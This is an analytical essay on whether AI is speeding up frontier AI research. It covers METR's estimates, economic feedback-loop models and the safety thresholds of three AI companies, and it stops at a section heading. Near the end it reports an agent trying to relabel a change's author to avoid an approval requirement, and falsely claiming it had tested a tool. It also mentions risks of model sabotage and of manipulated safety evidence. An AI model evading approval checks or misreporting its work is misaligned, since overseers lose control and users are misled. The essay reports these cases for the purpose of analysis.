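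Loss shows no similar speed-up in 2024, which makes sense if the improvement came from reasoning and reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in February, while the best public score on Epoch AI's index rose at about its usual rate until June and then stayed level through August. One possible explanation is that pre-training sped up while gains from reinforcement learning slowed, leaving the total about the same. Another is that the main benefits of better pre-training arrived with GPT-6 Astra and its successors, which came too late for that version of the index.

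The evidence for a second acceleration therefore comes mostly from inside two companies. Anthropic's evidence depends largely on unreleased models, and OpenAI's on a measure that covers only part of training. The acceleration could still be real, since a speed-up should appear first in internal data if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. But outsiders can't check this evidence with the tests they normally use.

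### What caused the speed-up

Even a well-measured acceleration doesn't establish a feedback loop, because progress also speeds up when a company buys more compute, hires more researchers or finds one very good idea. Reasoning models were one such idea, and they brought the clearest acceleration on record at a time when coding agents were too weak to have contributed much to it.

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks the same explanation may apply to Anthropic. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks Epoch AI's index down by company. The 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI, whose models were setting most of the records. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same factor of two. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has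 sped up once, and Anthropic may have made large-scale reinforcement learning work later than OpenAI did.

This account fits the timing well. The tools of late 2025 were probably not good enough to double a company's pace. In METR's trial, AI made open-source developers at most about 1.2 times as fast, though the trial probably missed the biggest gains. Anthropic's engineers were producing about 2.5 times as much code as before, which by Kwa's formula implies an uplift of about 1.6. Models released that winter had also been in development for months, with even older tools. AI assistance is a more plausible cause of the improvement in models that Anthropic built during 2026, when uplift was higher. But nostalgebraist's argument relies on a few noisy data points, and a company can benefit from both late reinforcement learning and better agents.

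Reinforcement learning can't explain the fall in OpenAI's loss, but other ordinary causes might. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and could use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime for several larger training runs in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks other explanations should be measured against it and criticizes METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power.

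The best way to separate such causes is to change one thing at a time. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) did this for public methods from 2019 to 2025 by training small models on different combinations of each year's model designs and datasets. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. They used far less compute than a frontier company does, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. The result still suggests that a company could speed up a great deal by buying or producing better data, even if its researchers had no better ideas. Nobody can run an equivalent experiment on AI assistance, since that would mean developing a frontier model twice, once without agents.

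The alternative is to subtract the effects of other causes. Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If each twelvefold increase raises capability by the same amount, doubling the pace requires two such increases in a year, or 144-fold growth. With compute still growing fourfold, better methods would have to make each unit 36 times as effective. That is more than three times the previous rate of software progress, since three threefold gains multiply to only 27. But if the company also began to grow its compute eightfold a year, a factor of 18 would be enough. Without knowing how much compute went into each model, an outsider can't tell how much of the acceleration could be due to AI. New staff cause the same problem, because an outsider can't separate their contribution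 to software progress from that of AI agents.

METR could attempt this subtraction because Anthropic gave it internal figures on compute, pre-training and reinforcement learning, as well as interviews and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If so, its central estimate of a doubling implies that progress without AI assistance would have been less than 1.5 times as fast as before. At the low end of METR's range, AI might have added only a little more than 15% to the old pace.

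Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain. METR's judgment still deserves weight because METR saw data that the LessWrong critics didn't, and because its staff had not expected the result. That judgment is good reason to believe that AI caused some of Anthropic's speed-up. It is much less certain that AI caused most of it, because nobody outside the two organizations can check how METR ruled out the alternatives.

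Future models should make the cause clearer. If Anthropic's acceleration came from one new training method, the company's scores should keep rising steadily at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. A strong feedback loop, in which each model helps to build the next, should speed up the rise again, even after allowing for growth in compute and staff.

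## Whether a speed-up would feed on itself

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Each better model could raise the pace again, or the pace could level off. Good ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and some research may depend on people or chips that AI can't replace. Economists have tried to measure how strong these limits are, but most of their estimates are too uncertain to distinguish a feedback loop that keeps accelerating from one that fades.

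### From uplift to the pace of progress

Amdahl's law, the rule behind the earlier ten-week example, also applies to the time between models. Suppose a new model takes four months, half of it spent on work that AI can help with and half on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the first half four times as fast, that work takes about two weeks, and the model is ready in two and a half months. That is 1 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6 times as fast. Making the work twelve times as fast raises the figure only to about 1.85, and even making it instant would raise it only to 2. A researcher can therefore truthfully report a twelvefold speed-up in their own work while their company produces new models less than twice as often as before.

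Amdahl's law treats research as a fixed list of steps, but researchers can change the steps. With more time for planning, they might design experiments that need fewer chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a more flexible calculation based on "compute multipliers", a term Anthropic has sometimes used for better algorithms and model designs. A method with a multiplier of 1.5 improves a training run as much as using 1.5 times the compute would. Two such methods together have a multiplier of 2.25. Effective compute, Cotra's measure of overall capability, is the training compute multiplied by all the multipliers.

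Better AI can help researchers find multipliers, but it doesn't add chips to the training run. Software progress therefore has to more than double in speed for the overall pace to double. Cotra estimates that it would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If their labor and the compute for experiments are about equally important, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

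The same reasoning can start from uplift instead. In the earlier example, a company's training compute grew fourfold a year while better methods made each unit of compute three times as effective. AI would then change that company's pace as follows:

| Uplift in researchers' work | Software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 4 times | 2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
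| 10 times | 3.2 times as fast | 2 times as fast |

Anthropic's uplift in the spring of 2026 was most likely 2 to 2.5 times, which would have raised the overall pace by only about a fifth to a quarter. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 10 times.

Cotra also arrives at an uplift of about ten times, by adding a step to the argument. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. After several months, the necessary uplift would be higher than the original 4 to 9 times. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to letting every researcher do ten days of work in each calendar day. That is better than having ten times as many staff, who would get in each other's way.

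Cotra points out that a tenfold uplift is close to the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's informal staff polls. But METR's estimate of the pace varies a lot with the method, which weakens the match. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. A fourfold uplift would be enough to explain that slower pace.

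### When a loop accelerates

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson weighed these effects in 2025, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, using a standard model from the economics of growth:

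growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is software quality, measured by how much a company gets out of a given amount of compute, R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the growth rate, perhaps because many teams are chasing the same ideas. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once software is twice as good.

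Some improvements can be made only once, so further progress has to come from different ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it, software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

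Suppose β is 1 and software takes 12 months to double for the first time. With r at 1.2, every doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%, so the next two doublings take 10.4 and 9.1 months. With r at 0.7, every doubling lowers the growth rate by about 19%, and the next two take 14.8 and 18.2 months. (In the first case λ is 1.2, so doubling the effort more than doubles the growth rate. That could happen if better software makes AI researchers more skilled as well as more numerous.)

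These differences look small at first but grow quickly. Ten doublings, which would make software about a thousand times as good, would take a little under six years with r at 1.2, ten years with r at exactly 1, and about thirty years with r at 0.7. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the formula would give infinitely good software in less than eight years. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, though the formula doesn't show when.

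The value of r also doesn't determine how large the initial speed-up is. If a company replaced a few thousand researchers with AI equivalent to millions of them, progress could jump even with r at 0.7. The pace would then decline, but several years' worth of ordinary progress might happen before it returned to its original level. A fading loop could therefore still cause the problems people worry about with a fast one.

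### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but researchers can infer their ratio, r, from past growth. When software improves at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles once.

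Tadepalli, an economist at the research group GovAI, estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of frontier companies about 2.4-fold. These growth rates have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where they are 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07.

Tadepalli compares this result with earlier ones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the history of computer chess, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) used computer vision, in which software learns to interpret images. Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI, made separate estimates for vision and language models. Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast research inputs grew.

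| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Frontier AI companies and models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

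Four of the five central values are above 1, which slightly favors an accelerating loop. But four of the six ranges extend well below 1, and the estimates aren't independent, because several share authors, fields or methods. Chess and vision may also be poor guides to research on frontier models. The estimate based on language models is the most relevant of the older ones, and the highest.

Much of the spread comes from disagreement about how fast software has improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates. One is that the compute needed for a given result in pretraining falls to a third each year. Two others, for the whole process of building a model, put the yearly gain at 3.5-fold and 10-fold. If research effort tripled every year, these three estimates would give r values of 1, 1.1 and 2.1. A fourth estimate,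 for pretraining at small scale, is 1.5-fold a year, which would give an r of 0.4.

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Most estimates count staff, because companies publish little else. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If those agents do useful research, effort has recently grown faster than the number of staff, and r has recently been lower than staff-based estimates imply.

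### When people still do part of the work

Eth and Davidson assume that AI has already taken over all of the research, so their calculation doesn't cover the present situation, in which AI does some tasks well and others badly. They also treat many weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli objects that by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

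Tadepalli's own model therefore treats research as a collection of tasks, all of them necessary. AI can improve by learning to do more of the tasks, or by using less compute on those it can already do. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks left to people would limit progress. A company whose AI only learned new tasks would have to spread the same chips over more work.

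Favaro and Clark disagree with the AI Futures Project about whether a strong loop requires full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if their share shrinks fast enough. Favaro and Clark could therefore be right even if AI never takes over every task. The acceleration would end if the share stopped shrinking, for example because models never acquired research taste.

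Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human share of research work is shrinking. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Given the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work people still do, so two doublings would leave them with 16% of what they do now. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in the time horizon to software, because some of it came from extra training compute.

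For learning new tasks, this gives a ratio of 3.45, well above 1. That may be too high, because METR's tasks have clearer goals than most research. Task length is also a crude guide to difficulty, since a hard step, such as noticing that an experiment doesn't answer the question, may take a person only ten minutes. Tadepalli's 95% range for the ratio runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so even by this estimate the condition might not hold.

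Efficiency is the more likely limit, because its ratio in the table is 1.07. Efficiency here means how much compute it takes to run a model, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run at once. Tadepalli's best evidence is the falling price of getting a fixed score on a graduate-level science test with openly available models. Alone, it would put the ratio at about 1.36. But it covers few models and a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lower the ratio to 1.07 but measure something slightly different.

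To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli cautions against treating this as a 49% probability that progress would keep accelerating, because the inputs are too uncertain and describe past rather than current AI development. The runs are more useful for comparing the two conditions, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them.

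### A threshold for each new model

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a METR researcher, ask how much more research a company must get out of each improvement in its models for the speed-up to feed on itself. A company could check every new release against this threshold.

They assume that r is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. Progress then accelerates only if research effort more than doubles each time software efficiency doubles. In Epoch AI's data, doubling a model's effective compute raises its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. So for progress to accelerate, a 4.5-point gain has to more than double research effort, which works out at roughly 15% more research for each point.

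The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the first version of Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no uplift at that time and use the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's March 2026 poll as the later figure. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

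Even 9% is a generous estimate, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and covers only researchers' own work. If labor and compute matter equally, quadrupling labor only doubles research effort, and the gain drops to about 4% per point. The calculation is also rough because the poll respondents were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

However, an average over 16 points doesn't show how the gain changed. Coding agents were of little use at first and improved quickly in 2026. If all of a fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point has probably been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their September calculation also came before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

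Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a loop could pass the threshold for a while and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole about 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on it can add little. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast. AI is best at this kind of optimization, where a computer can measure the result, so they think a temporary growth spurt is likely.

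The acceleration might also remain narrow. AI could become much better at coding, mathematics and improving algorithms without becoming equally good at work where success is harder to measure. The feedback loop would continue, because it needs only the skills used in AI research, but hospitals and factories might benefit little. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they point out that a narrow system might discover a method that makes AI better at everything.

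### Whether chips would hold the loop back

In all of these calculations, an AI company can make more progress by adding research labor. But researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, and a million AI researchers can't run a thousand times as many experiments as a thousand people with the same number of chips. Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute for their experiments and for training the final model.

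AI companies use a very large part of their compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments and other preparatory training.

How much the shortage of chips matters depends on how easily labor can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, and extra labor is worthless without extra compute. The higher σ is, the more a company can make up for missing experiments with careful thought, better theory or cheaper tests. Suppose labor and compute are equally important at first, and AI then multiplies the labor while the compute stays the same:

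| σ | Research output with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |

The row for 0.5 gives the same results as Amdahl's law, and the row for 1 is Cotra's assumption. Below 1, research output has a ceiling, however much labor is added. At 1 or above, it has no ceiling, though limited compute still reduces what each extra researcher adds.

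Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI research. They looked at how AI companies' use of labor and compute changed as the relative cost of the two changed. In their baseline model, labor and compute were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips might not stop the loop. In an alternative model, which accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as models grow, they estimated σ at about 0, so more labor would achieve little without proportionally more compute.

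The two results differ so much because they come from different ways of counting experiments. If a company's compute grows tenfold, it can run ten times as many experiments of the old size. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models, and those have also grown tenfold, the company can run no more experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on research compute and wages. Both co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive.

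Another result cited by Cunningham and colleagues supports the pessimistic version. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so some methods are valuable mainly in very large training runs. If a company stopped adding compute, automated researchers might eventually run out of improvements that work at the scale its existing compute allows. However, researchers can often test a method on several small models of increasing size and predict how it will do on a large one, so the result doesn't prove that every useful experiment has to be large.

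Eth and Davidson reply to the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Software progress would then increase both the labor and the number of experiments a company can run. This is a good answer if researchers can keep learning from models of the same ability, but it is much weaker if they have to experiment on the latest models, because the saved compute then goes into larger experiments instead of more of them.

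Whether this reply to the compute objection is right matters about as much as the value of r. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, if software progress adds only labor, r has to be above about 1.8, instead of 1, for the loop to accelerate. Of the central estimates in the earlier table, only the one for language models, 1.89, is that high. If software progress also reduces the compute each experiment needs at the same rate, the threshold goes back to 1.

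### Compute in Anthropic's acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI, according to Lorica. METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also saw no sign of strong diminishing returns, according to Mowshowitz.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that compute for research matters as well as compute for training. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, because otherwise they would have ideas they couldn't test. By Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labor makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labor and compute makes it four times as fast. After including the likely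 growth in research compute, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

This disagreement is partly about what to count as AI's effect. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, one could count the chips as part of that effect. But a forecast should treat them separately, because a company can copy an AI researcher in moments, while someone has to build, pay for and power every chip. If much of the acceleration depended on a growing supply of chips, it would slow when that growth slowed. Governments could then also slow the loop by limiting research compute, as Tadepalli points out.

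METR's failure to find a bottleneck is only modest evidence that none exists, because a company that is quickly adding compute may not hit the limit that a software-only loop would. The finding also covers only one company and one year, and outsiders can't check the redacted parts of METR's evidence.

Rising revenue could eventually ease the shortage. Better models earn more money, which buys more chips, which help to build better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a larger version of their model, and note that in some circumstances it could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone could not. The economic loop would be slower than the software loop because it depends on factories and power plants. Local opposition to data centers could also slow it, and at least 20 US projects were canceled in the first three months of 2026.

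### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is the rate at which frontier models are becoming more efficient. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. When the runs are ranked by how fast efficiency improved, the acceleration sustained itself in 85% of the fastest fifth and in none of the slowest fifth. AI companies could calculate the rate by recording how much compute successive models need to reach the same score on the same tasks.

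Cunningham and colleagues list other figures they think companies could publish. One is the training compute of models released since 2024, on which public data is scarce. Another is how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI agents. There is no public data on how much they spend running agents for research, although this is the input that a feedback loop would increase.

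A company could test whether labor can replace experiments by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing the results. This would be expensive, but less so if the extra labor came from AI agents instead of people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone were almost as good as doubling both, compute would not be much of a bottleneck. The managers could be wrong, as developers have been when estimating their own speed.

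Companies also need a better measure of how much each new model adds to research. METR's randomized comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 is a start. Repeating it with each major release, on a wider range of research tasks, would show whether the gain per point of capability is approaching the 15% threshold. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, according to Tadepalli, but it published only the totals. The individual ratings would show which tasks people still do and whether the share of such tasks is shrinking as fast as Tadepalli's model assumes.

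The most direct test would be for a company to give one research group a fixed number of chips and staff for a year, let it use each new model as it arrived, and track how quickly it found improvements. If the group sped up with each new model, that would be strong evidence of a software loop. If it sped up only when given more chips, the pace of the loop would depend mainly on how fast manufacturers can make chips.

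## How developers define the danger line and test for it

AI companies have to act before anyone can run a year-long experiment on the feedback loop. Their safety frameworks commit them to judge, as new models appear, whether AI has become so good at AI research that it requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold for making this judgment. By November 2026, outside evidence indicated that Anthropic was roughly at its threshold. The company maintained that it had not crossed the threshold, but some reviewers doubted this.

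### Three companies' thresholds

The wording Anthropic adopted in July 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which is probably the field its models are best suited to and is easier to assess. Faster AI research could also bring on all the other dangers in the policy very quickly.

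Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, AI that did all of their work for $4 billion a year would qualify, but AI that could replace only nine in ten of them would not at any price.

A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also meets the threshold. Anthropic must see capabilities improving, or expect them to improve, twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. That pace must also be double the fastest Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

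This test measures the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, compute triples and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognize by either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. At that pace, an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

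Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels as well. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially". A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

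| Threshold | What meets it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI could replace all research staff at up to 5 times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Mandatory outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delays under certain conditions |
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a mid-career engineer | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or 5 times the 2024 pace for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
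| DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Security against criminal groups and insiders |
| DeepMind, automation | AI could replace any Google team that works on improving AI | Security against most attacks by leading states |

DeepMind also reviews the safety of large-scale internal use at these levels.

As written, OpenAI's Critical level has the most drastic consequence but also the highest threshold. Anthropic would act if AI progress reached double its normal pace, and OpenAI if it reached five times its 2024 pace, though models should reach OpenAI's High level well before then.

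### What Anthropic would have to do

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, a developer whose models cross the automated R&D threshold should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a major state couldn't use the models, or stolen copies of them, to cause a catastrophe, and that insiders, including the chief executive, couldn't either. The developer should also argue that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Because AI might be doing much of the safety analysis by then, Anthropic wants developers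 to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic's commitment to this standard depends on what its competitors do. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay development as needed until it makes the argument or loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it promises to match them and to delay until it can. Neither promise applies in a close race with a competitor that hasn't contained the risk.

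Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research and complete logs of critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Anthropic started the security research in the spring of 2026, although it had not crossed the threshold. The main new obligations at the threshold would therefore be the conditional delays and an outside review of any risk report with important redactions.

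Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that if careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky expected some people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the company had warned it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. That is true, but a company is under more pressure to follow a rule if it must revise the rule in public before breaking it than if the rule already contains the exception.

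### How the line moved

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or by causing a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, according to ETO's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. In March 2025 the company split the threshold into two levels. The lower one, AI R&D-4, kept the entry-level researcher criterion.

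The main danger at the AI R&D-4 threshold was that AI systems might sabotage work inside the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, because the precaution didn't depend on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

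Two weeks later, the rewritten policy dropped AI R&D-4. Sabotage, which AI R&D-4 had addressed, now falls under a new threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. This threshold covers systems with enough access and independence that their sabotage could make a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic considers it similar in spirit to AI R&D-4. Mythos 5 meets it, and Anthropic believes that several of its past models would too. The automated R&D threshold covers the danger of rapid progress, and its bar for replacing people rose from one entry-level researcher to the entire research staff.

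Anthropic now accepts that its models are past the line for sabotage and argues case by case that the risk is low, so it has not simply raised the threshold. But there is no intermediate step between today's models and the automated R&D threshold. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

Anthropic also had to clarify what it means by doubling. The February version described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to researchers' productivity, and in April the company specified that it meant progress in capabilities. Doubling the pace of that progress might take about a tenfold increase in productivity.

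The threshold for a doubling also depends on the baseline. On Epoch AI's index, doubling the pace from before reasoning models means gaining 12 points a year, while doubling the more recent pace means gaining 28. Anthropic had good reason to stop using 2018–2024 as its baseline, because reasoning models had sped up progress without much help from AI. But progress must now be much faster to count as a doubling.

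In its July revision, Anthropic decided that AI wouldn't cross the threshold by only offsetting a slowdown, because the trend might continue without accelerating. For example, good ideas might become so scarce that a company's progress would slow to half its former pace without AI, but AI makes up the difference. AI would then account for half of all progress, but the pace wouldn't have changed. Anthropic added that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

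Anthropic's decision makes sense if the only worry is that society will have less time to react. The other common worry is that people will understand and control less of the research, which could happen however fast the research moves. The threshold for misaligned AI covers some of this danger, but a company could hand over most of its research to AI without meeting the test for acceleration.

### The Mythos 5 decision

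Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 9, 2026, and Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to everyone. The company could argue that its two previous models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, hadn't crossed the threshold because the more capable Mythos Preview hadn't. Mythos 5 was its most capable model yet, so Anthropic had to assess it directly.

Developers could once safely conclude from automated tests that a model couldn't greatly accelerate research, because models failed at research tasks that a skilled person could do in a few hours or days. But Mythos 5 beat the highest human threshold on every test except one, which involved writing a compiler. There it passed 85.3% of the complex tests, short of the 90% that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work. The automated tests can no longer rule out that a model could replace researchers, and Anthropic has stopped relying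 on them. High scores don't prove that it could, though, since the tasks are much better defined than most research.

Anthropic then considered whether Mythos 5 could replace its research staff. It relied mainly on the experience of employees, who had used the model extensively before release, and concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. To support this, the company published mistakes from the 886 internal uses described earlier.

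Some of these mistakes are more worrying than a wrong guess. In one case, a code change needed two approvals because an AI agent had written it. Claude followed a note it had saved for itself and tried to record the user as the author, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval. A permission check stopped it. In another, Claude told a user that it had verified a reporting tool "end-to-end". It had never run the tool, which failed as soon as the user tried it.

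These mistakes are good evidence that Mythos 5 couldn't replace the whole staff, because someone had to catch them. They are weaker evidence that the model wasn't close to doing so. Anthropic chose the examples partly for their severity, and a list of failures doesn't show how much supervision the model needed on average, or how soon a better model might need much less. Staff know the work better than any outsider, but they may also be inclined to think they are hard to replace.

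Anthropic used three kinds of evidence to test for acceleration. Its capability index showed no further acceleration after Mythos Preview. The automated tests showed capabilities improving at about the expected rate. Internal measures, which combine productivity estimates with data on staff's AI use and output, put AI's effect "well short" of doubling the pace. The gains were mostly in engineering and much less in research judgment.

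Anthropic had published some of its internal measures in *When AI builds itself* but kept most of them private for competitive reasons. The index was public but too imprecise for one more model to show whether the pace had changed. Outsiders therefore had to take much of the argument on trust. The company also made the final decision internally. Its experts wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided.

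### METR's check

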